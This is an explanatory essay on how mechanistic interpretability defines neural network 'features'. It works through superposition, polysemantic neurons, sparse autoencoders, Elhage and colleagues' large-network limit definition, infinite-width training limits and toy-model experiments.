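# Defining features through the limit of ever larger networks

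## Neurons, directions and why features are hard to define

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying the numbers inside it as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers mostly explain networks in terms of *features*, which are roughly properties of the input that the network seems to represent as one item, such as a curve in a photograph or the fact that a passage is in Korean. The word has no agreed definition, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers one candidate, which defines a feature as a property of the input to which any sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition is indirect because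 of how networks store information and because two simpler definitions ran into problems.

### Neurons and directions

A neuron in an artificial neural network multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

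A layer of n neurons produces n numbers for each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a single vector in n-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space. A *direction* is any fixed weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of the third plus 0.8 of the seventh. An individual neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Some features line up with individual neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at a different orientation. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons were full of curves. When the researchers rotated a picture that excited one neuron, its activation gradually fell and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also set the weights by hand, based on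 their understanding of the algorithm, and got a detector that behaved much like the original.

Other features do not lie along any single axis. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender is a direction even though no single coordinate carries it. Elhage and colleagues generalise from such cases to the claim that when two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The features can be very complicated functions of the input; only the step from features to activations is linear. One reason to expect this format is that a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so it can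 pick out a feature stored as a direction in a single step. How far the idea holds is an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence, cites a number of counterexamples and treats the idea as an approximation that works in some settings.

The architecture determines whether it makes sense to look at the axes at all. Rotating a word embedding at random and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that follow changes what every coordinate means but not what the model computes, so the original axes aren't special. This no longer holds when there is an activation function between the two rotations. A ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.4, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ because the ReLU acts on each axis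 separately, which makes the axes different from all other directions. Such a layer has a *privileged basis*, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. A privileged basis gives features some incentive to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### One neuron, several meanings

Neurons often respond to several unrelated properties. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*, while a neuron that responds to one property is *monosemantic*. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it show cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each recognisable as itself. This is evidence against the neuron responding to something subtle they have in common, such as an arrangement of round shiny things. Language models also have polysemantic neurons.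 *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Neurons with several meanings make it much harder to read an algorithm off the weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider individually.

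The leading explanation for why training produces neurons that respond to unrelated things is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues thought they saw this in InceptionV1. One neuron specifically detects cars, by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the information about cars is spread across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together, and the network needs one fewer neuron.

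A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Using nearly perpendicular directions for features causes *interference*, where one active feature makes every feature whose direction overlaps with it appear slightly active too.

Some arithmetic shows why superposition can be worthwhile despite the interference between features. In a space of 400 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.05 (0 would be perpendicular, 1 identical). If 10,000 features have random directions in that space and each is present in one input out of a thousand, about ten are active at once. Each adds an error of around 0.05 to the reading of any other feature. The errors partly cancel because their signs differ, so the total is roughly 0.16 against a true signal of 1. A ReLU with a somewhat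 negative bias can remove most of that error. If each feature is instead present in half of all inputs, some 5,000 are active at once and the error rises to about 3.5, which drowns out the signal. Superposition therefore works only when features are *sparse*, meaning rarely present.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a very small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

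That settles the matter for toy networks, but in large language models superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. People often confuse it with polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons and of which superposition is one possible cause. Bricken and colleagues give an example of another. Imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and data with four equally common features, A to D, only one of which is ever present, each of which determines the next word. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The model therefore does better with a polysemantic neuron, even though no directions overlap.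 This suggests that removing superposition would not by itself make neurons interpretable. Bricken and colleagues had also trained models with activations so sparse that superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

Their alternative was to leave the model unchanged and untangle its activations afterwards with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, simpler network trained to approximate each activation vector x of the first as a sum x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Here b is a constant vector, the d's are directions from a learned dictionary, and the f's measure how strongly each entry is active on this input. The dictionary has more entries than the layer has neurons, and the training penalises large values of f so that only a few entries are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 entries, which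 they found considerably more monosemantic than the neurons. Researchers commonly call these entries "features", but the method doesn't guarantee that they are. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the decomposition is not unique, and they advise treating any choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis still to be tested.

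### Two definitions that did not work

Interpretability researchers still use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions and the components of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular computation) among the things they call features, and attributes the ambiguity to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Elhage and colleagues wanted a word for everything they and others had seen neurons and directions respond to, from curves and dog heads to famous people and emotions. They tried two other definitions before arriving at the one about large networks.

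The first definition was that a feature is any function of the input. Olah and colleagues' 2020 glossary similarly defined a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning a rule that assigns one number to each input. This definition is too broad. If one function measures how much cat there is in a picture and another measures how much car, their sum and difference are also functions of the input, so they count as features too. Elhage and colleagues wanted to treat cat and car as features, and cat+car and cat−car as mixtures of features, but this definition doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

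Algebra doesn't settle which functions are basic, either. Adding cat+car to cat−car and dividing by two gives cat, so one could just as well start from those two strange functions and call cat the mixture. Under this definition, the output of neuron 4e:55 is as good a feature as any other, and calling the neuron "polysemantic" no longer identifies a problem with it. Olah and colleagues had avoided this with a further term, the "pure" feature, which responds to only a single latent variable (an underlying quantity that varies in the data). But deciding what counts as a single latent variable raises the original question again. Elhage and colleagues thought the definition missed that the interesting properties seem to be basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and that the same ones form reliably in one model after another.

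Their second attempt defined features as the properties humans can understand. This definition fits the known examples and excludes cat+car, which nobody would regard as a concept. They objected to it using the example of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts how proteins fold. Suppose AlphaFold has learned some chemical structure that matters for folding and that no chemist yet understands. By the second definition, that structure would become a feature only once a chemist understood it, even though the network's weights would not have changed.

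A milder case of this had already occurred with the early neurons of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found some that respond to fine detail on one side of their window and blur on the other. These neurons confused them at first, but the pattern is a good clue to the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background, and in retrospect it looks simple. There may also be properties that people never come to see. Bereska and Gavves mention adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. On one interpretation, the network is responding to real patterns that mean nothing to humans. Bereska and Gavves conclude that a definition should not depend on human concepts.

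Human concepts also have no fixed size. In the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is more or less simple than "dog". Requiring features to be understandable does not settle these questions, because people understand both concepts.

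Yet the human-centred definition is hard to give up, because the features researchers can work with are the ones they can label. Barez and colleagues, for example, say that a concept need not have any natural human description, but a page later they use "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. The features nobody has labelled may still matter most for the purpose that drives much of this research.

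### Why a list of features needs a definition

That purpose is safety, and in particular showing that a model will *not* do something. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent; a model that tells no lies in ten thousand test conversations may tell one in the next. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, describes another route to claims such as "a model will never lie". If researchers had a complete set of a model's features, they could go through them all and so say something about everything the model might do, including in situations that no one had thought to test. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative. Elhage and colleagues had already tied it to superposition. They reasoned that in a layer with a privileged basis and no superposition, the features would simply be the neurons, so listing the neurons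 would list the features. With superposition this no longer works, and it is not even clear how many features there should be.

Some researchers doubt that a complete list of features is worth pursuing. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* objects that a network may contain knowledge without having a feature for it. A chess program could move its knights correctly using many small circuits and rules of thumb, with no direction that stands for "how knights move". A complete list of features would then miss part of what the program can do. This objection seems right, and it limits what we could conclude from such a list. Nanda (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering altogether, towards problems where it can measure progress on specific tasks.

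But even a goal much smaller than the full ambition requires a definition. Suppose an auditor wants to report that one layer of a model contains no feature for deceiving the user. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries on a single layer of 512 neurons. An auditor could search a small dictionary, find nothing, and then find a candidate in a larger one. Whether the report was false depends on whether that extra entry is a feature of the model or a by-product of the dictionary's size. To decide, the auditor needs a rule for what counts as a feature. The rule must exclude some functions of the input, and it must apply even to properties that nobody understands yet.

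## What the limit definition says, word by word

Elhage and colleagues' third definition is that features are the properties of the input that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". On this view, a network mixes cats and cars in one neuron only because it has too few neurons. With enough neurons, it would have one for cats and another for cars, so cat and car are features and cat+car isn't. The definition also avoids the AlphaFold objection, because a network can have a neuron for a property that nobody understands. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is "slightly circular", but think it avoids the problems of the other two.

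### The footnote

A footnote to the definition calls it trickier than it looks and compares its form to the "epsilon-delta" definitions of calculus. A sequence of numbers tends to zero if, for any margin of error, every term past some point stays within that margin of zero. That point can come later for a smaller margin, just as the size that counts as "sufficiently large" can differ from one feature to the next.

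This lets Elhage and colleagues hold two views that sound contradictory. Arbitrarily large models can still have a large fraction of their features in superposition, yet any given feature should eventually get its own neuron, as long as the importance curve (how much each feature matters to the training loss, from the most important to the least) isn't flat. Suppose, for illustration, that the feature ranked k-th in importance gets a neuron once the network has 10 × k neurons. A network with a million neurons then has dedicated neurons for only the top 100,000 features. If there are infinitely many features, as they often imagine, infinitely many lack their own neuron at every network size. But the five-millionth feature still gets one once the network has 50 million neurons. Mathematicians call this pointwise rather than uniform convergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026)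 draws the same distinction for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

At the end of the footnote, Elhage and colleagues say the definition helps with curve detectors, which researchers find in many models above some minimal size. They concede that it doesn't help with the "much more common case" of features that people only hypothesise about or only observe in superposition. This is a large concession because superposition is the subject of their paper.

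They wrote the paper with this definition in mind but were not "overly attached" to it, and thought it important not to settle on any definition too early. Two years later, one of them co-wrote *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), which describes features in this sense as whatever an "infinitely large" network might devote a single neuron to. Wattenberg and Viégas note that the field has no consensus definition, and they prefer to think of a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computation. Their paraphrase of the limit definition differs from the original in two ways that matter. It drops "reliably", and it replaces a large finite network with an infinite one.

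They also question the phrase "properties of the input". Some features may represent what the network is about to do, such as "open mouth", or an intermediate step in its computation. Strictly, these still qualify, because everything a network computes is a function of its input, but describing them only by the inputs that trigger them may miss what they do.

### Three readings that disagree

The paper's main text requires that large networks *reliably* have the neuron, but the footnote requires only that there is some "large enough model size such that it gets a dedicated neuron". A third condition falls between these two. Let p(N) be the fraction of training runs at network size N that end with a neuron dedicated to the property.

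- **Once:** p(N) is above zero at some size N.
- **Always:** there is a size N₀ such that p(N) = 1 at every size from N₀ upwards.
- **Usually:** there is a size N₀ such that p(N) is at least 1 − δ at every size from N₀ upwards, where δ is a small failure rate, such as 10%.

A property that passes "always" also passes "usually", and one that passes "usually" also passes "once", but the reverse need not hold. The table below uses invented counts to show how much the three tests differ. For each property, it lists how many of the 20 networks trained at each of five sizes have a neuron dedicated to that property. The verdicts assume that the results at the largest size hold at all larger sizes.

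| Property | 1,000 neurons | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 256,000 | Once | Usually (δ = 10%) | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curve | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| bicycle | 0 | 7 | 15 | 19 | 19 | yes | yes | no |
| dog | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| cat+car | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |

The dog neuron disappears at 64,000 because the larger networks have a separate neuron for each breed instead, which is called feature splitting. Dog remains a feature under the "once" reading, however large the networks get. Under the other two readings it never was one, and the breeds may not be features either, since their neurons may split in a still larger network.

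The last row shows that "once" is too weak. If we treat "cat face, car front or cat leg" as a single property, then at least one network has a neuron dedicated to it, namely InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55. The property would therefore count as a feature under "once", which is the same problem we had with the definition that counted every function of the input.

Requiring a feature to appear reliably excludes mixtures that arise by accident, but some mixtures may recur across models. In toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tended to end up in exactly opposite directions, which suggests that the statistics of the data strongly influence which features share space. They had considered detecting polysemantic neurons by comparing models, but that method assumes each model groups features at random. Similar networks trained on similar data could instead repeatedly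 produce the same cat-and-car neuron. Only a larger network, with room for both features, would represent them separately, so the definition needs "sufficiently large" as well as "reliably".

"Always" is too strict. Training starts from random weights, and at any size there may be a tiny chance of a start so unlucky that the neuron never forms. One such run in a billion would disqualify the property. "Usually" is the version worth keeping. A stricter form requires that for every δ > 0, however small, some N₀ works. This means that p(N) tends to 1, and it comes closest to a real epsilon-delta definition. The bicycle property would fail this stricter form if, at every size, the neuron failed to form in one run in 20.

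No finite set of experiments can prove or disprove the "usually" in the definition, because any conclusion extrapolates to larger networks. If the neuron is missing at a size of 256,000, it may still appear in a larger network, and if it is present, it may split at a million.

### Dedicated

Researchers can judge whether a neuron is dedicated to a property by its weights, its activations or its effects, and the answers differ. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) measured both weights and activations for the same neurons. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data that fell into 25 clusters, with 60 coordinates per input. For each cluster, one coordinate signalled membership and another determined the correct answer, so the network had to identify each input's cluster and apply that cluster's rule.

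Their weight measure is the cosine of the angle between a neuron's weight vector and the plane spanned by one cluster's two coordinates. They call a neuron specialised if this cosine is at least 0.9. Their activation measure is the share of the neuron's total squared activation that comes from its own cluster. A neuron that fires equally for all 25 clusters scores 0.04. In the table, a neuron counts as monosemantic if it scores above 0.5. The rows are four activation functions: ReLU, a smooth variant of it, and two that multiply a pair of weighted sums. The last column is the product of the two before it.

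| Activation function | Neurons in active use | Specialised by weights | Of those, monosemantic by activation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

By weights alone, the GELU network has by far the largest share of dedicated neurons, but it falls behind ReGLU and SwiGLU when neurons must pass both tests. This is because the coordinate that determines the answer in cluster 3 varies just as much in the other 24 clusters, where it doesn't affect the answer. A neuron can therefore have all its weight on cluster 3's two coordinates and still fire for inputs from every cluster.

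The ReLU network also had about 600 specialised neurons for 25 clusters, or about 24 per cluster. So "a neuron" in the definition must mean "at least one neuron".

Barez and colleagues also require an effect on the model's behaviour. They define a neuron as polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and if changing its activation alters the model's behaviour in connection with both. A neuron that responded to both cats and cars would not be polysemantic if nothing downstream used its response to cars.

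The measure that Elhage and colleagues use is geometric. In their toy models, each feature i has a direction vector Wᵢ in the hidden layer. They define its *feature dimensionality* as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator is how strongly the layer represents the feature. The denominator counts how many features share its direction, with partial overlaps counting partially.

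Two features that point in exactly opposite directions have vectors 1 and −1 on a single axis. For each feature, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so D = 1/2, or half a dimension. In a regular pentagon, five vectors of length 1 are 72 degrees apart. Each overlaps with its two neighbours by cos 72° ≈ 0.309 and with the other two by cos 144° ≈ −0.809. The denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × (−0.809)² ≈ 2.5, so D = 2/5. The five features' dimensions add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. Elhage and colleagues observed that the total generally matches the number of dimensions when the features are packed efficiently.

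In models trained to squeeze 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions, the values of D clustered at particular fractions instead of spreading out evenly. Each fraction corresponds to a shape: 3/4 to a tetrahedron, 2/3 to a triangle, 1/2 to an opposite pair, and 2/5 to a pentagon. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and any value between 0 and 1 indicates superposition.

D has two limitations. A feature with a very short vector and no overlap with any other also scores 1, because its length cancels out of the fraction. So D measures how much a feature overlaps with others but not how strongly the layer represents it, which requires checking the vector's length separately. The sum also runs over all features, so calculating D requires the full list of them. Experimenters have that list for a toy model because they wrote it themselves, but for a real network they are still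 trying to find it.

Most of these measures also require a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can greatly change the size threshold. Suppose the selectivity of the best neuron for some property rises smoothly from 0.7 in a network of 1,000 neurons to 0.9 in one of 10,000. A researcher who requires 0.7 will report a threshold of 1,000, and one who requires 0.9 will report 10,000. Zhao points out more generally that a cutoff can make steady improvement look like a jump. The clustering in the toy models is somewhat reassuring, because a feature that goes straight from 1/2 to 1 crosses every cutoff in between at the same network size. The toy models don't establish whether features in real networks jump this way.

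### Neuron

A neuron in Elhage and colleagues' sense requires a privileged basis, so the definition doesn't apply to every layer. It does apply to the layers of an image classifier and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer also has a *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output and from which every later layer reads. Elhage and colleagues class it with word embeddings as a representation with no privileged basis. It therefore contains no neurons in their sense, and no feature in it can have a dedicated neuron, however large the network is.

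Requiring a dedicated neuron is awkward for the residual stream, where a transformer's layers exchange information. A property could be present there and important to the model without any MLP layer having a neuron for it. The definition could instead require a dedicated *dimension*. D is suitable for that, because rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged. But this condition is weaker. Two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are perpendicular, so each has D = 1, but both neurons of the layer are polysemantic because each responds to both features.

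### Reliably

A fraction of training runs means little unless it is clear which runs count. At a minimum, the runs differ in their random initial weights. Abedsoltan and colleagues varied those weights and the random selection of training batches, but kept the data fixed. A stricter test would also vary the data or the architecture. Elhage and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind, since they give the example of curve detectors in vision models generally, not in repeated runs of one model.

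Whether a property is a feature depends on the distribution of data, though, so changing the data too much changes the question. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a detector for floppy ears might be among the most valuable features for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in which telling dog breeds apart is a central task. The same detector would be useless to a network of any size trained on satellite images. The claim "floppy ear is a feature" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the distribution. Zhao similarly requires any claim that an ability emerges with scale to specify the sequence of models, the distribution of test questions and the scoring rule.

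It is also unclear whether "will dedicate" refers to the best possible network of a given size or to the one that training produces. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained ten toy models for each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. In another, with five features in two dimensions, gradient descent worked so poorly that they fitted each model several times and kept only the best. Selecting runs this way is reasonable for studying which arrangement is optimal, but it is less informative about how often ordinary training finds that arrangement. For someone auditing a model that a company trained once, only the network that training produced matters.

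Showing that a property appears "reliably" takes many training runs. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 20 fails, a researcher needs 59 successes in a row. Three runs, the number Abedsoltan and colleagues used, rule out very little, because a property that half of all runs miss would still appear in all three one time in eight. Nobody trains 59 copies of a frontier language model, so for the largest networks, the claim that a property appears reliably has to rest on evidence from smaller ones.

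### Sufficiently large

A network can grow in width (neurons per layer) or in depth (number of layers), and for many properties, adding width alone will never produce a dedicated neuron. Each neuron in the first hidden layer of an image classifier depends on a single weighted sum of pixels, and no such sum separates dogs from everything else. Even a trillion neurons in that layer would not include one for dogs, although a combination of many neurons might distinguish them. A dog neuron needs earlier layers that detect ears and snouts.

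Size also interacts with data and training time. If a property occurs once in ten billion words, a network trained on one billion will probably never be exposed to it, however many neurons it has. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on only a handful of the inputs. With 100 training examples, essentially no neuron was aligned with the task, but with 1,000 a few were strongly aligned, though most still were not. Someone who tested only the smaller dataset might have concluded that 512 neurons were too few.

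Elhage and colleagues mention only model size. The most charitable interpretation is that everything else grows with it, just as developers usually train larger models on more data. But everything can grow together in many ways, and these may not all lead to the same set of features.

### Infinitely wide networks

Wattenberg and Viégas's "infinitely large" network has an exact counterpart in theory, where mathematicians study what happens to a network as the number of neurons per layer, n, goes to infinity. Even when only the width grows, there are several possible limits, depending on how the weights and the learning rate scale with n. In some of them, training does not change any individual neuron.

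Consider a network with one hidden layer, whose output is a weighted sum over n neurons. The sum grows with n, so it has to be scaled down. One option is to multiply the output by 1/√n, which is called *neural tangent kernel* scaling, or kernel scaling for short. Another is to multiply it by 1/n and raise the learning rate in proportion to n, which is called *mean-field* scaling. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, work out what one step of training does in each case. The table gives the rough orders of magnitude.

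| | Factor on the output | Learning rate | Change in each neuron | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel scaling | 1/√n | fixed | 1/√n | n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1 |
| Mean-field scaling | 1/n | proportional to n | 1 | n × 1/n × 1 = 1 |

Both networks learn, since their outputs change by a useful amount. Under kernel scaling, however, each neuron's activation changes by only about a tenth when n is 100 and a thousandth when n is a million. The output still changes because, as *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains, very many tiny changes reinforce one another. In the limit, the neurons don't change at all. The network becomes a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples, using a measure of similarity fixed before training begins. Göring and colleagues reach the same result through statistical physics, finding that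 in this limit a neuron's weights have the same distribution after training as before.

In the kernel limit, then, training dedicates no neuron to anything, so by the limit definition there would be no features. Read literally, though, the definition could still be met by chance, because an infinitely wide layer of random neurons contains one that points almost exactly in any given direction. With 60 input coordinates, the chance that a random neuron comes within a cosine of 0.9 of a given direction is about 3 in 10²³, so a layer with some 10²³ neurons would probably include one. But the network would not have *dedicated* that neuron to anything. The definition should therefore require that training produced the neuron, or at least that such neurons are more common than chance would make them. Abedsoltan and colleagues made this comparison with chance by randomising the directions of the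 weights, and the share of specialised neurons fell to effectively zero.

Ordinary practice can also lead to the kernel limit. Yang and Hu studied a large family of scalings, in which the size of the weights and the learning rate can depend on powers of n in any combination. They proved that every scaling in the family for which training neither diverges nor stalls has either a kernel limit or a limit in which the hidden activations keep changing, but not both. The default scaling in PyTorch, a popular software library, diverges in wide networks unless the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and with that learning rate it has a kernel limit. Yang and Hu stress that this result concerns the limit and is consistent with the learning people see in finite networks of the same kind. But if a researcher widened a vision model under the default settings and held the number of training steps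 fixed, the curve detectors would in theory gradually disappear. As with the dog in the invented table, there would be curve neurons at moderate sizes and none at very large ones.

Yang and Hu's remedy is a scaling called *maximal update*, which lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging. For a single hidden layer, it is equivalent to mean-field scaling. Theorists call the result a "feature-learning" limit, meaning that the network's vector of hidden activations changes during training by an amount that doesn't vanish as n grows. Elhage and colleagues would mean something stronger. Training can't produce dedicated neurons without such a change, but the activations could change a great deal while every neuron remained a mixture.

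Feature-learning limits suggest where reliability could come from. Yang and Hu found that the neurons in a very wide layer behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution. Suppose that, after training, a fraction q of this distribution consists of neurons dedicated to some property. A layer of n neurons then has no such neuron with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand, 37% of layers with 1,000 neurons lack one, compared with 5% of layers with 3,000 and practically none with 10,000. The "usually" reading would hold for every property with a q above zero, but rarer properties would need wider networks, much as Elhage and colleagues expect.

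This picture leaves out that, if q stays fixed, much of the extra width goes into copies, so the network with 10,000 neurons has about ten for the same property. Neurons are also not really independent. When Göring and colleagues treated them that way, their theory predicted roughly when learning would set in but badly underestimated how well the network did afterwards. In the real network, a neuron that starts out slightly better aligned with the task receives larger updates, which align it further. As the error shrinks, the other neurons receive weaker signals and weight decay (a standard pressure towards small weights) dominates, leaving a few specialists among many idle neurons. The theory matched the experiments only after they changed it to let the network favour the relevant inputs. Which neuron specialises therefore depends on chance, so "reliably" can only mean that some neuron does.

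In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested how close practical networks come to such a limit. They call a property of a network consistent if, beyond some width, its values all lie in a small interval with high probability. This definition has the same form as the "usually" reading. Using maximal-update scaling, they trained networks of many widths and compared their losses, their predictions on individual examples and their internal representations. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, a width of 128 was essentially enough for consistency over one full pass through the data. On ImageNet, four passes required a width of about 512. A transformer trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles needed a width of around 4,000 for one pass, well below GPT-3's 12,288.

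This is good evidence that something converges as networks widen, but the width needed increases as training goes on. On ImageNet and on language, networks of different widths agreed early in training and then diverged, the narrowest first. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks didn't match a single wide one, so the wide network has learned something that the narrow ones have not. This would be expected if the extra neurons went to extra features, though it could have other causes.

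Vyas and colleagues compared attention matrices, pooled histograms of the inputs to all the neurons in a layer, and tables of how similar the layer's responses are to each pair of inputs. They did not follow individual neurons either. Rotating the whole layer leaves such a table unchanged, but it can turn neurons that each detect one feature into neurons that respond to a mixture. Two networks can therefore have identical tables even if only one of them has a neuron for curves.

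## When theory says a feature gets its own unit

Theorists choose the features in toy networks, so they can work out when a feature gets its own unit and whether adding width helps.

### The toy model and its three outcomes

Elhage and colleagues built their toy model around a compression task. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) most of the time. With probability p it is present, and its value is then a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then recover them:

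h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ that stands for feature i in the hidden layer. To read the feature back, the network measures how far h points along that same direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The training loss is the average over inputs of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The n inputs play the part of the neurons in an imagined, much larger network where every feature already has its own neuron, and h plays the part of the smaller network that researchers can observe. The model therefore takes the list of features as given and asks only how a small network stores them.

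After training, the network handles each feature in one of three ways. It may leave the feature out, in which case Wᵢ has a length near zero and the output for that feature is constant. It may store the feature in a shared dimension, so that Wᵢ has a length near 1 but overlaps with other features' directions. Or it may give the feature a dedicated dimension, with Wᵢ perpendicular to all the other directions.

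Two forces decide between these outcomes. If the final ReLU is removed, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term rewards the network for representing features, and the second penalises it for overlaps. In this linear version it never pays to store more than m features, so the network keeps the m most important ones and ignores the others.

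The ReLU removes the errors that some overlaps would cause. Suppose only feature i is present and Wⱼ points partly in the opposite direction to Wᵢ. The reading for feature j is then negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. Errors remain when several features are present at once, which happens less often as p falls.

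Elhage and colleagues saw this in a model with 20 features, five dimensions and importances that fell as 0.7ⁱ. When every feature was always present, the five most important each got their own dimension. As p fell, the network stored additional features as opposite pairs, starting with the less important ones, until even the most important feature shared its dimension. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

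### From dimensions to neurons

The hidden layer in that model has no activation function, so it has no privileged basis and no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there too, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and trained networks with ten features, five neurons and importances of 0.75ⁱ. For each setting they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

| Activation probability p | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several | Features stored |
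|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the second row, the three most important features still have their own neurons, while the next three share two neurons. One of these three features turns on both neurons, one turns on only the first, and one turns on only the second. In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs.

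Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this model. The hidden ReLU doesn't help with the task, so the network learns to bypass it where possible, for instance through large positive biases that keep every neuron in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. They therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which requires the ReLU. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without any neuron serving more than one.

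These networks had 100 features, 40 neurons and importances of 0.8ⁱ. With p at 0.3 or above, every neuron was monosemantic. At 0.1 a few were slightly mixed, and at 0.03 a small number were highly mixed and represented features of low importance. More neurons became mixed as p fell further, and at 0.001 all of them were. At intermediate values of p, the neurons that stayed monosemantic tended to represent the most important features.

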